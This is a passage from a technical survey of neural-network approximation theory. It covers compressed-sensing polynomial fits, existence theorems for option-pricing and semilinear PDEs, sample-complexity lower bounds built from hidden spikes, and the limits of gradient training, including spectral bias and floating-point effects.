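The weights assigned to the variables are also a poor guide to which polynomials to use. The functions 1/(1.1 − y₁) and sin(1000y₂)/(1.1 − y₁) can have the same weights, 10 for y₁ and zero for y₂, but only the second needs terms in y₂, and it needs them up to very high degrees. A practical method therefore has to find the important terms from the data.

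### How many samples the polynomials need

If the important variables can be anywhere in the infinite list, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks as the sample size n grows. Adcock and colleagues therefore strengthen the condition by replacing each bⱼ with the largest of bⱼ, bⱼ₊₁, …, so that variables must become less important further down the list. Even then, no method can guarantee a better rate than n^(−(1/p − 1/2)), even if it is given the bⱼ and chooses each sample point based on the earlier values.

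Compressed sensing nearly reaches this rate from random points. The stronger condition makes it possible to draw up a finite list of candidate polynomials that contains a good approximation. High degrees cause a second problem, because a scaled Legendre polynomial of degree ν rises to √(2ν + 1) at the ends of the interval, where random points seldom fall. Some sets of s polynomials therefore need about s² samples. The remedy is to penalise each coefficient in proportion to its polynomial's peak, which discourages high degrees. With high probability, the error is then at most a constant times

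(n/log⁴ n)^(−(1/p − 1/2)),

plus terms for errors in the data and for inexact optimisation.

The logarithm has a large effect at realistic sample sizes. The theorem's candidates use only the first n′ − 1 variables, where n′ is n/log⁴ n rounded up. For n = 1,000, log⁴ n is about 2,300, so n′ is 1 and the only candidate is a constant. The guarantee covers non-constant fits only above about 5,500 samples, and a million samples give n′ = 28. In their 2020 experiments, Adcock and Dexter obtained nearly eight digits of accuracy with compressed sensing from about 1,000 samples, so the method can do far better than the theorem guarantees.

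### Computing the polynomials with a network

A network can compute any chosen set of Legendre polynomials by multiplying their factors. For example,

(3y₁² − 1)/2 · y₂ = 1.5 · (y₁ − 0.577)(y₁ + 0.577) · y₂

is a product of three factors, apart from the constant, and each factor is a weighted input plus a bias. In general, a polynomial of total degree D has D such factors. A binary tree of two-number multiplications computes the product with a depth of about log₂ D. Yarotsky's squaring network performs each multiplication for ReLU, and a few tanh neurons do the same with fewer layers. Activations such as max(t, 0)² give exact products. Placing the trees side by side computes all the chosen polynomials at once, and the output layer adds them with the right coefficients.

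The s polynomials can be chosen so that, whenever one is included, every polynomial with equal or lower degree in each variable is included too. A polynomial of total degree D therefore requires at least D others, so no degree exceeds s. With this bound, one can prove that there exists a tanh network with width of order s² and depth of order log s that has the same error rate, s^(−(1/p − 1/2)), as the best s polynomials.

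### Practical existence theorems

In 2020, Adcock and Dexter proved what they call a practical existence theorem for finding the output weights from samples. It specifies a network, a training loss and a number of samples that together guarantee a rate.

The hidden layers have fixed weights and compute approximations of all the candidate polynomials. Only the output weights z₁, z₂, … are trainable. Training minimises

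√(average squared error on the samples) + λ · (u₁|z₁| + u₂|z₂| + …),

where uᵢ is the peak of the ith polynomial and λ is a fixed number. The output depends linearly on the trainable weights, so this loss is convex and every local minimum is global. It is the compressed-sensing problem with each polynomial replaced by a network that closely imitates it. The proof then checks that the recovery guarantee survives these small replacements.

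For analytic functions of d variables, the 2020 theorem bounds the uniform error by C · exp(−γ · s^(1/d)). With n samples, s can be as large as √n, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound falls like exp(−γ · n^(1/(2d))). For eight variables, n^(1/16) rises only from 1.5 at a thousand samples to 2.4 at a million.

The 2024 version covers infinitely many variables and tanh networks. With high probability, any trained network whose loss is within δ of the minimum has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times

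(n/log⁴ n)^(−(1/p − 1/2)) + δ + the error in the data.

Unlike most results so far, this theorem bounds the approximation, sampling and optimisation errors together. If each output is an entire pressure field instead of a number, the bound includes another term for the error in representing that field on a computer. The same network and loss work for every p below 1, and the user does not need to know how strongly the function depends on each variable.

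The depth is at most a constant times log n, but the bound on the width is n^(3 + log₂ n), or about 10³⁹ neurons for a thousand samples. This bound is loose because it uses n in place of n′. Even so, the general estimate allows up to 19 billion candidate polynomials for a million samples.

Because only the last layer is trained, the theorem does not describe ordinary deep learning, which trains every layer. The specially built network also shares the weaknesses of polynomials, so it would fail on the half-space function just as they did. Adcock and Dexter do not claim that their construction is practical or numerically stable, and Adcock and colleagues see no benefit in running it instead of compressed sensing.

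They value the theorem as a benchmark. It proves that a network trained on n samples can match the best known method for analytic functions, so a shortage of data does not explain why ordinary networks were so much less accurate than the polynomials on the analytic function of eight variables. Adcock and Dexter conclude that a better design of the network and the loss might close the gap, and perhaps beat the polynomials. The theorem also bounds the error by the number of samples, which are scarce when each one requires a simulation. According to Adcock and colleagues, the standard statistical bounds for fully trained networks give a rate of n^(−1/2) at best, slower than the benchmark for every p below 1.

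Their other reasons are more tentative. Researchers could start from the fixed weights and train all the layers, as those in medical imaging do with networks derived from optimisation algorithms. Deleting all but the n′ largest output weights after training reduces the width to order n² and preserves the error bound up to constants, which suggests that sparse networks can perform well. Adcock and colleagues also note that the theorem's networks are much wider than they are deep, which matches practical experience in scientific computing. This agreement is weak evidence, because the width comes from the long list of candidate polynomials, not from how networks learn.

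The same method works with other building blocks. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) replaces the polynomials with functions whose frequencies lie mostly in a limited band, and replaces the penalised loss with one close to ordinary least squares. The guarantee covers every minimiser, which matters because a training problem with more weights than samples can have many. *Optimal deep learning of holomorphic operators between Banach spaces* (2024) proves that one such problem has uncountably many minimisers.

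### Option prices as averages over random paths

For some differential equations, random simulation replaces polynomials. The Black–Scholes equation gives the price of an option, a contract whose payoff depends on the future prices of d assets. A bank may hold options on dozens of assets, which makes a grid over all their prices infeasible.

Grohs, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *A proof that artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality*, proved that networks can represent the solution at a moderate cost. For every number of assets d and every error ε up to 1, there is a network with at most

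C · d^C · ε^(−C)

parameters that approximates the option price to within ε. The error is an average over starting prices in the unit cube, and C depends on neither d nor ε. The theorem requires that networks of similarly moderate size can approximate the payoff, and that the drift and volatility of the prices depend linearly on the prices, up to a constant.

The proof is easiest to follow for a basket call option, which pays the amount by which a weighted sum of the final prices exceeds a fixed level K, or nothing if it does not. By the Feynman–Kac formula, the solution at the starting prices x₁, …, x_d is the expected payoff over random price paths that start there. In the Black–Scholes model, a path multiplies each xⱼ by a random growth factor Gⱼ that does not depend on xⱼ. If the basket has weights wⱼ, the payoff along one path is therefore

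max(w₁G₁x₁ + … + w_dG_dx_d − K, 0).

As a function of the starting prices, this is a single ReLU neuron with weights wⱼGⱼ and bias −K. The average over M independent paths is a shallow network with M neurons.

If the payoff has a standard deviation of at most σ at every starting price, Barron's argument for random neurons gives a set of M paths with a mean-square error of at most σ²/M. The network takes its weights from the growth factors of these paths and uses the same paths for all starting prices.

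With σ = 0.2 and 100 assets, 10,000 paths give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.002. The network has 102 · 10,000 + 1 parameters, or about a million. A grid with ten intervals per axis would have 11¹⁰⁰ points, or more than 10¹⁰⁴.

For other payoffs, a small network that computes the payoff replaces the single neuron, and M copies of it run in parallel. Grohs, Hornung and colleagues use this construction for options on the largest or smallest of the d prices. Since M grows like ε^(−2), so does the number of non-zero weights, provided the payoff network does not grow as ε shrinks. Counting the zero weights between copies as well raises the bound to ε^(−4).

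A bound that grows polynomially can still be very large. For a time horizon of 1, the formula for the constant in the general theorem gives more than 10³⁰⁰, even with every other quantity at its smallest permitted value. The basket calculation shows that this constant is far larger than necessary, at least for simple payoffs.

The network's weights come from simulated paths, not from training. In the basket example, one can build the network by sampling paths at random, because with probability at least 3/4 the resulting root-mean-square error is at most twice the guaranteed value. But this network is a Monte Carlo simulation with its random numbers stored as weights, and building it requires knowing the equation. The theorem does not show that gradient descent from random weights would find this network or an equally good one.

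### Equations that contain their own solution

In the Black–Scholes equation, the price is an expected value of a known payoff. This is no longer true for semilinear equations, such as

∂u/∂t = ½Δu + f(u),

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the d space variables. Equations of this type describe chemical reactions that spread by diffusion, and some forms of option pricing. If u starts as g, the solution satisfies

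u(t, x) = E[g(x + W_t)] + ∫₀ᵗ E[f(u(s, x + W_(t−s)))] ds,

where W is a random walk in continuous time and E is the expected value. The unknown u appears on both sides. One can start with a rough guess for u, insert it on the right, and repeat. But if every evaluation of u takes 1,000 random samples, each of which needs further evaluations of u, five rounds take 10¹⁵ samples.

The multilevel Picard method avoids this growth by estimating the differences between successive rounds. These differences become small, so the later rounds, where each sample takes more computation, need few samples. For the equations the method covers, the amount of computation grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can reproduce one run of the method exactly, which extends the theorem for Black–Scholes equations to semilinear ones.

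*Residual neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality for semilinear heat equations* (Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) proves a version for residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The network carries x and a running total from block to block, and the blocks add the terms of the Picard estimate to that total one after another. Earlier proofs needed an activation that can pass a number on unchanged, as ReLU can. In a residual network, the shortcut connections between blocks do this, so activations such as tanh are also allowed.

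If the starting value is a sum of functions that each depend on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, the number of parameters is at most a constant times d^(4+ξ) · ε^(−(3+ξ)), where ξ can be any positive number. A tenfold increase in d multiplies this bound by slightly more than 10,000, and a tenfold smaller error multiplies it by slightly more than 1,000. The reaction term f must have a bounded slope, which excludes the standard example u − u³ unless it is cut off at large values. Mukhammadiev and Salimova list related theorems for equations whose reaction term also depends on the gradient of u, for more general drift and diffusion, and for processes with jumps. Their own result, like the original theorem, proves that a network exists but gives no way to train it.

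### What is known when the network is trained

The deep Kolmogorov method turns a differential equation into a regression problem. It draws random times and positions, simulates paths from each of them, and trains a network to predict the average final value. Cîmpean, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Error analysis for the deep Kolmogorov method*, bounded its mean-square error for the heat equation, which has no reaction term. For ReLU networks with n random starting points, smallest hidden width W and largest hidden width W′, the bound is a sum of three terms:

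- an approximation error of c · W^(−2/(d+5))
- a sampling error of (R + W′)^(cL)/√n, where R limits the size of the weights and L is the depth
- c times the expected optimisation error.

The curse of dimensionality returns in the first term. With 20 space variables, the exponent is 0.08, so cutting the approximation term to a tenth requires a network about three trillion times as wide. The rate is this slow because the proof treats the solution as a general function with two continuous derivatives and does not use the random-path construction. Cîmpean and colleagues do not prove that any training algorithm makes the third term small, and they describe a full error analysis of any reasonable deep-learning method for such equations as essentially a fundamental open problem.

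## Why a good network may not be recoverable from samples

The sample-based guarantees for analytic functions require knowing in advance that the target is analytic. If we know only that small networks approximate the target well, the samples may be too few to determine such a network, even with perfect training. Adcock and Dexter used the term "theory-to-practice gap" because their trained networks fell short of the accuracy shown to be possible by approximation theorems. The term now also refers to a proved difference between the rate in the number of weights and the rate in the number of samples.

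### Two rates for the same functions

In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) define a class of functions by the rate at which networks can approximate them. For a given rate a and maximum depth L, a function on the d-dimensional cube belongs to the class if its values lie between −1 and 1 and if, for every N, some ReLU network with depth at most L and at most N non-zero weights approximates it with a uniform error of at most N^(−a). In the simplest case, all the weights must also lie between −1 and 1. At a = 5, doubling the number of weights divides the guaranteed error by 32.

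The other rate describes how fast the error can fall as the number of samples n grows. Here an algorithm is any rule that picks n points, receives the exact values of f at those points and returns a function. It may pick the points at random, and there is no limit on its computing time. Let b be the largest exponent for which some algorithm guarantees an error of at most a constant times n^(−b) on every function in the class. Training a network with Adam is one such algorithm, so it cannot guarantee a better rate than b.

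For polynomials, the two rates agree, with both exponents equal to r/d on functions with r bounded derivatives. A polynomial has little freedom between well-placed sample points. With one input, n values determine every polynomial of degree below n. To form a spike of width h in the middle of the cube, a polynomial needs degree about 1/h and therefore about h^(−d) coefficients, roughly as many as there are cells of that width. The number of neurons a ReLU network needs to form a spike does not depend on the spike's width.

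Grohs and Voigtlaender show that m bits are enough to describe any function in the network class with an error of about m^(−a). But point values are a poor way of finding those bits.

### Hiding a spike between the samples

With one input, three ReLU neurons form a hat of height 1 centred at z:

[ReLU(x − z + h) − 2 · ReLU(x − z) + ReLU(x − z − h)]/h.

The hat function rises from 0 at z − h to 1 at z and falls back to 0 at z + h. With d inputs, a network can add up one hat per coordinate, subtract d − 1 and apply one more ReLU. Each hat is at most 1, so the sum exceeds d − 1 only where all d hats are positive. The output is therefore a spike that is zero outside a cube of side 2h. The spike takes 3d + 1 neurons, or 46 for 15 inputs, however small h is.

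A sample point detects the spike only if it lies within h of the spike's centre in every coordinate. Each sample therefore rules out a cube of possible centres with volume (2h)^d, and n samples rule out a volume of at most n · (2h)^d. If h = n^(−1/d)/4, this bound equals 2^(−d), so for at least half of the possible centres, no sample detects the spike. In high dimension, the samples can miss a spike that is not narrow. With eight inputs and 1,000 samples, the spike is 0.21 wide, and the samples miss it for more than 99% of possible centres.

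The algorithm cannot distinguish such a spike from its negative, so its error on one of the two is at least the size of the spike. The same argument applied to the bumps in the noise-free limit for smooth functions, but unlike those bumps, each of these targets is represented exactly by a small network.

Drawing the sample points at random doesn't help. If the spike's position and sign are random, any set of points the algorithm draws will miss it entirely with probability at least 1/2. Choosing each point based on earlier values doesn't help either, because as long as those values are zero, the algorithm proceeds as it would for the zero function. Grohs and colleagues point out that measuring derivatives at the sample points would not reveal the spike, because its derivatives are also zero at any point that misses it.

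### How the spike's size fixes the exponent

The size of the spike depends on how we measure error. The Lp norm averages the pth power of the absolute error and takes the pth root. It is the root-mean-square error for p = 2 and approaches the uniform error as p grows. A spike of height λ occupies a fraction of the cube's volume proportional to 1/n, so its Lp norm is about λ · n^(−1/p).

The spike has to belong to the class, and steep slopes need many weights when every weight is at most 1, so λ cannot be 1 for every n. If it could, b would be at most 1/p. A network can multiply a signal by N by copying it N times in one layer and adding the copies in the next. Each pair of layers contributes a factor of N, so a network with depth L and about N weights can reach slopes of about N^q, where q is L/2 rounded down.

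The spike has a slope of λ/h, so the network needs about N weights, where N^q = λ/h. For smaller networks, the class still requires an error of at most N^(−a). The network that always returns zero meets this requirement if λ ≤ N^(−a). The tallest spike allowed therefore has λ = N^(−a), and combining the two equations gives

λ = h^(a/(a+q)).

Since h is proportional to n^(−1/d), the best exponent in the Lp norm satisfies

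b ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · a/(a + q).

Increasing a lowers the spike, but a/(a + q) always stays below 1, so the height is never much smaller than the width and the class always contains spikes with a slope of about 1. Greater depth makes steep slopes easier to produce, which allows taller spikes and lowers b. Larger weights have the same effect, since letting them grow like N^θ adds θL to q.

### The results of 2021 and 2025

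For the uniform error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the bound is exact for every maximum depth L of at least 3:

b = (1/d) · a/(a + q).

Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which samples f on a regular grid and copies the value at the nearest grid point, attains this rate. Some network with N weights is within N^(−a) of f and has slopes of at most about N^q, so the interpolation error is at most about N^(−a) + N^q · n^(−1/d). Choosing N to balance the two terms gives the exponent above. No way of training a network can therefore improve on this exponent in the worst case over this class. If the depth may grow without limit, b is zero, and no algorithm can guarantee an error that falls as a power of n.

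For the root-mean-square error, the 2021 paper left a wide range. It showed that b is at least 1/(2 + 2/a) and at most 1/2 + a/(a + q), so for very large a it could be anywhere between 1/2 and 3/2. Grohs and colleagues narrowed this range in 2025. The earlier proof combined many spikes, whereas theirs places a single spike at random, as described above, and gives the bound on b for every p. However large a is, b is at most

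1/p + 1/d.

The bound is 1/2 + 1/d for p = 2 and 1/d for the uniform error. The table shows both for eight inputs, a maximum depth of 4 and weights of at most 1.

| Rate a in N | Best exponent in n, uniform error | Data needed to halve the uniform error | Upper bound on the exponent in n, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 17 million times | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 66,000 times | 0.56 |
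| 10 | 0.104 | 780 times | 0.60 |
| Limit of large a | 0.125 | 256 times | 0.63 |

With 20 inputs, the exponent at which root-mean-square error falls with the number of samples is at most 0.55. Reducing the error tenfold then takes at least 66 times as much data in the worst case, whereas approximating the function that much more accurately takes only 1.6 times as many weights if a = 5. As the number of inputs d grows, the bound approaches 1/2, the rate of Monte Carlo simulation, so no algorithm can do much better than that on the whole class. Grohs and colleagues do not know whether a better proof would remove the extra 1/d.

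Grohs and colleagues also extended the result to neural operators, which are networks that take an entire function as input. For example, a neural operator can map a rock's permeability at every point to the water pressure. Such a problem contains d-dimensional problems for every d if the input functions vary independently in infinitely many directions. The term 1/d can then be made arbitrarily small, which leaves b ≤ 1/p for any a. For uniform error over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs, b is zero. The result covers the widely used deep operator networks and Fourier neural operators. Grohs and colleagues suggest that it may explain why experiments with neural operators show clear rates in the number of samples but rarely match the theoretical rates in the number of parameters.

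The proofs depend on the activation function. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (Abdeljawad and Grohs, 2023) proves a similar result for the squared ReLU, max(t, 0)², with networks of depth at least 5. Its upper bound on the uniform exponent approaches 8/d for large a, which is weaker than the ReLU bound but still shrinks with dimension. According to Grohs and colleagues, nobody has proved such a gap for smooth activations such as GELU, a relative of ReLU that is common in neural operators.

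### How many samples a given network needs

An exponent does not give the number of samples for a particular accuracy. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, calculated explicit numbers for a class that contains all ReLU networks with L layers, a width of up to 3d and weights of at most c. To guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024, any algorithm needs at least

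2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights of up to 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The network itself has only about 11,000 weights and biases.

This number is so large partly because networks of this shape can be extremely steep. The same theorem gives a worst-case error of at least 46 million after a single sample, so reaching 1/1024 means shrinking the error by a factor of nearly 50 billion. Even shrinking it by a factor of 1,024 would take at least 10⁴⁵ samples, because each halving of the error requires 2¹⁵ times as many.

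Tighter limits on the weights greatly reduce the lower bound. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the square root of this sum is at most 2 in each layer, and the same holds for the biases, the lower bound for an error of 1/1024 falls to about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples. For an error of 0.01, it is about five. Berner and colleagues note that, with strong regularisation, the exponential growth appears only at very small errors. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound for networks with small weights and moderate accuracy, although the number of samples actually needed may be much higher.

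### Average error and worst error in trained networks

Berner and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 random samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), a one-input function similar to those in the 2020 experiments. The average absolute error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, about 70 times the average and about 6% of the function's range. The large errors occurred in small regions of the input interval.

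In a larger experiment, they drew 40 teacher networks with random weights for each of two input dimensions, one and three, and used Adam to train student networks on 100 to 100,000 samples. They varied the width, batch size and random seed, for a total of 8,640 runs. For each sample size, they took the best training set-up and recorded its error on the hardest teacher. The uniform error, which is the largest error over all inputs, was clearly larger than the average errors at every sample size. In one case with 100 samples, the uniform error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.00039. The teacher in that case had spikes between the sample points, much like the targets in the proof.

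With one input, the uniform error seemed to stagnate as the sample grew, probably because training limited the student networks' accuracy. The theorem does not explain the stagnation, because its lower bound for one input falls like 1/n. Interpolation on a regular grid attains that rate, so a thousand times more data should allow an error a thousand times smaller.

### Where the barrier does not apply

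The theorems bound the error on the hardest function in a class, but particular functions can be much easier. On particle collisions with five independent variables, Bahl and colleagues measured exponents of up to 1.93 in mean-square error, compared with a corresponding worst-case limit of 2 · (1/2 + 1/5) = 1.4. Berner and colleagues leave open whether most functions in their class are about as hard as the worst one.

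The barrier also does not make learning in mean square intractable. The lower limit of 1/(2 + 2/a) that Grohs and Voigtlaender proved for b does not depend on d, and it is already 0.42 for a = 5. For networks with bounded outputs, standard statistical bounds give a required sample size roughly proportional to the number of weights times the depth. These bounds assume that one can find the network that fits the samples best, which may take too much computing time. The gap in mean-square error is therefore mainly a loss of speed, since an error that could fall like N^(−5) in the number of weights falls only about as fast as 1/√n in the number of samples.

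Barron functions show the same contrast between the two measures of error. Voigtlaender (2022), in *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, found the best rates for recovering them from noise-free values at freely chosen points. Up to logarithmic factors, the error with m samples shrinks as m^(−(1/2 + 1/d)) in root-mean-square and as m^(−1/d) uniformly, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, a tenfold smaller root-mean-square error takes 66 times as much data, and a tenfold smaller uniform error takes 10²⁰ times as much. The metric entropy of the class has the exponent 1/2 + 1/d for both errors, so the functions are about as easy to describe to a given uniform accuracy as to the same root-mean-square accuracy, but far harder to recover from samples.

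The algorithm behind Voigtlaender's upper bound uses compressed sensing on small parts of the cube and joins the results. It has to be non-linear, because Barron's limit for fixed bases also applies to linear recovery methods. Voigtlaender does not track how the constants depend on d, so the good rate might appear only for very large samples.

Extra knowledge about the target can remove the barrier if it rules out the spikes. A bound on the slope is not enough, since the class contains spikes with a slope of about 1. Grohs and colleagues expect the gap to persist under such a bound. Bounds on higher derivatives help more, because they force narrow spikes to be low. With r bounded derivatives, the uniform error can fall like n^(−r/d). An analytic function cannot contain such a spike, because if it is zero throughout any small region, it is zero everywhere.

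Berner and colleagues describe one way to use such knowledge, which is to fit a polynomial to the samples and then represent it as a network. The practical existence theorems for analytic functions rely on essentially this method.

Grohs and colleagues leave open whether the same limits hold for measurements that depend on the whole function, such as averages. The proof uses only the fact that values at points carry no information about regions further away. They expect such measurements not to help in general, but think they could improve the rates on a more restricted class.

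### Can the bounds explain the plateaus?

Grohs and Voigtlaender present their theorem as a proof of the gap that Adcock and Dexter observed. The theorem does predict one kind of plateau. For a fixed sample size n, adding weights cannot reduce the guaranteed error below a level that depends on n, so the error on the hardest functions must level off as the network grows.

The theorem implies that every algorithm does badly on some function in the class, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to do badly on Adcock and Dexter's analytic function of eight variables. Polynomials approximated that function far more accurately than the networks did with equally few samples, so the theorem does not explain the networks' result.

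The mechanism in the proof is still relevant to smooth targets. Adcock and Dexter's 20 × 200 network matched its samples but had a sharp spike between two of them that was absent from the target. A smooth fit would also have matched the samples, but training produced the spiky one. The slow uniform rate that Ding and colleagues proved for least-squares ReLU fits to smooth targets reflects a similar weakness. A shortage of samples can thus hurt a ReLU network on a smooth target because of which network is chosen among those that fit the data, rather than because of a limit on every algorithm.

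Accuracy also plateaued in experiments with no shortage of samples, such as Sharma and Kaplan's student networks and Fokina and Oseledets's fit to x². In these cases, the shortfall in accuracy must come from the training.

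## Why gradient training may not reach the good network

For shallow networks and a few families of target functions, mathematicians have worked out how long gradient descent takes to find a good network. This time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Other theorems guarantee that gradient descent reaches a good network, but some require networks far too large to build.

### Training as a moving cloud of neurons

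Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously and the training time t replaces the number of steps. In *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Wojtowytsch and E (2020) study this flow for shallow networks whose output is the average of W neurons aᵢ · σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Each neuron is a point with coordinates (a, w, b) in a space of d + 2 dimensions. Training moves the W points through this space, and each point's motion depends on the others only through the current error of the whole network. The network's output depends only on how the points are distributed, so an infinitely wide network can be described by a continuous distribution. A theorem about the distribution therefore applies to networks of every width.

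Let S be the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the neurons, which is their mean squared distance from the origin. In suitable units of time, the loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √S therefore grows by at most √(t · D) up to time t, where D is the total drop in the loss so far. Since D cannot exceed the initial loss, S grows at most linearly in t. In the long run its growth is slower than linear, because the remaining drop in the loss shrinks toward zero.

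The network's Barron norm is at most (6 + 4√d) · S, so it also grows more slowly than t. A function that needs a large Barron norm therefore takes a long time to learn.

### How slowly the error must fall

Some functions with bounded slope need very large norms, as a rough comparison of averages shows. Over n random points in the cube, the average of a Barron function of norm κ differs from its true average by at most about κ/√n. The distance from x to the nearest of these points is a function with slope at most 1. It is zero at all n points, but its true average is about n^(−1/d). A network can approximate it well only if κ/√n is at least about n^(−1/d), which requires κ to be at least about n^(1/2 − 1/d). In terms of this minimum κ, the error n^(−1/d) is κ^(−2/(d−2)).

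For functions with r bounded derivatives, smooth bumps of height n^(−r/d) take the place of the distance function. The same calculation gives the bound of κ^(−2r/(d−2r)) that Na and Yang proved for r below d/2. Replacing κ by t and squaring gives the fastest possible decay of the mean-square error on the hardest targets:

- t^(−4/(d−2)) for functions with a bounded slope (Wojtowytsch and E)
- t^(−4r/(d−2r)) for functions with r derivatives (Na and Yang).

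For any larger exponent, the error of some target exceeds the corresponding power law at arbitrarily late times.

| Inputs d | Derivatives r | Largest exponent in t | Training time for a tenth of the mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.22 | 32,000 times |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 100 | 1 | 0.041 | 3 × 10²⁴ times |
| 100 | 2 | 0.083 | 10¹² times |

At r = 2 and d = 20, the bound is fairly mild. To cut the error to a tenth, a grid needs 100,000 times as many parameters, while the theorem requires only 100 times as much training. Actual training may be slower. If the loss falls steadily, an argument by Wojtowytsch and E lowers the largest exponent from β to β/(1 + β). Here it falls from 0.5 to 1/3, so the same reduction in error takes 1,000 times as much training.

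More neurons or samples do not help, because neither number appears in the bound on S. Activations that grow faster than ReLU help a little. For networks of fixed width with the activation max(t, 0)², Na and Yang's largest exponent at r = 2 and d = 20 is 0.75.

Wojtowytsch and E also trained networks with 1,500 ReLU neurons on 20,000 samples in several dimensions. One target was the difference between the distances from x to two fixed points, which is a Barron function, and its loss fell almost identically in every dimension. Training slowed noticeably as the dimension rose for the other target, which was built from the largest coordinate of x and is not a Barron function.

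### Where the bound does not apply

The second target is hard for shallow networks but easy to represent with deep ones. Since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v), a deep ReLU network can compute the largest coordinate exactly by comparing coordinates in pairs, then comparing the winners, until one remains. The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and nobody has shown that deep networks need as much training time.

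They also concern the worst target in a large class. Na and Yang's bound requires r < d/2, so it does not apply to functions of one or two inputs, where many of the recorded plateaus occurred, or to Adcock and Dexter's analytic function of eight variables.

The scaling of the network matters too. Dividing the sum of neurons by W keeps S moderate at the start. Many practical initialisations correspond to dividing by √W instead, which makes the output weights √W times as large in the units of the theorem. S is then already of order W before training begins, so its slow growth is no longer a constraint. Very wide networks of this kind can fit almost any data while their weights barely move, but they learn some parts of the target much more slowly than others.

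### High frequencies come last

If the weights barely move, the output is close to a linear function of them. Let e be the list of errors at the sample points. One step of gradient descent with step size h changes e to e − hKe, where the matrix entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a correction at point j changes the output at point i. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K multiplies by a number μ. Each step multiplies this pattern by 1 − hμ, so ℓ steps multiply it by (1 − hμ)^ℓ. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) proves this formula for models that are linear in their parameters.

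The step size h cannot exceed 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the corresponding pattern would grow instead of shrinking. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1, h is 1 and another pattern has eigenvalue 0.001. The pattern with eigenvalue 1 disappears in one step, while the other takes about 4,600 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its initial size.

Patterns with small eigenvalues usually oscillate fast, so gradient training tends to learn slow oscillations first, a preference called spectral bias. *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (Gentile and Welper, 2022) calculates the eigenvalues exactly for a shallow ReLU network with one input in which training moves only the kinks. The patterns are sine waves, and a wave of frequency ω has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/ω². A wave that oscillates ten times as fast therefore takes a hundred times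 as long to learn.

Training time grows much faster with frequency in high dimension. For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) shows that the eigenvalues of a ReLU kernel fall like k^(−(d+2)), where k plays the role of frequency. Doubling the frequency then multiplies the training time by 2^(d+2), which is 1,024 for d = 8 and about four million for d = 20.

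Smooth activations make the problem worse in this regime. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues decay as a power of the frequency for ReLU but exponentially for infinitely smooth activations such as tanh.

Learning high frequencies slowly keeps a network from fitting noise early in training. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) makes this point, but notes that a kernel method that learns this way keeps a useful rate in high dimension only if the target's smoothness grows with d. The linear picture does not fit every network. Adcock and Dexter's large networks produced sharp spikes between noise-free samples of a smooth target, which a strong preference for low frequencies should have prevented.

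### A floor far above the rounding error

Spectral bias can make a slowly falling error look like a plateau. For example, a target function of one input with a jump is made of waves whose amplitudes are proportional to 1/ω, where ω is the frequency. If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/ω², training learns frequencies up to about √t in t steps. The unlearned waves leave a mean-square error proportional to 1/√t, which is a straight line on a log-log plot.

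When the eigenvalues fall exponentially, training for t steps fits only frequencies up to a limit proportional to ln t, and the remaining error is proportional to 1/ln t. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces that error by only a third, so the error curve looks as if training has finished.

Rounding can then stop the slow decline entirely. For a pattern with eigenvalue μ and error e, one step moves the weights by about h · √μ · e. If h = 1, μ = 10⁻¹⁰ and e = 0.001, this is 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight near 1 does not change if the step is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the error stays at 0.001 even though the arithmetic is accurate to about 10⁻⁷.

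This large spread of eigenvalues is called ill-conditioning, and it matches the steep and flat directions that Michaud and colleagues found in the loss of a small tanh network.

Floating-point arithmetic also restricts which ReLU networks training can build. In Yarotsky's network for x², the number of linear pieces doubles with each step of the construction. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (2022) proves that the number of pieces created during training in floating-point arithmetic grows at most polynomially in the number of parameters and iterations. Training therefore cannot build very deep constructions of this kind. This limit cannot fully explain Fokina and Oseledets's failed fit to x², because their error of 0.1 is larger than the error achievable with only two linear pieces.

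### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Some good networks are out of reach of every training algorithm, however long it runs. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proved this for problems in which a network has to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns, as in medical imaging. For any whole numbers K > 2 and L, there are classes of such problems for which accurate networks exist, but

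- no algorithm can compute a network with K correct digits with a probability above 1/2
- some algorithm can compute a network with K − 1 correct digits, but the amount of training data it needs has no upper limit
- some algorithm can compute a network with K − 2 correct digits from at most L training samples.

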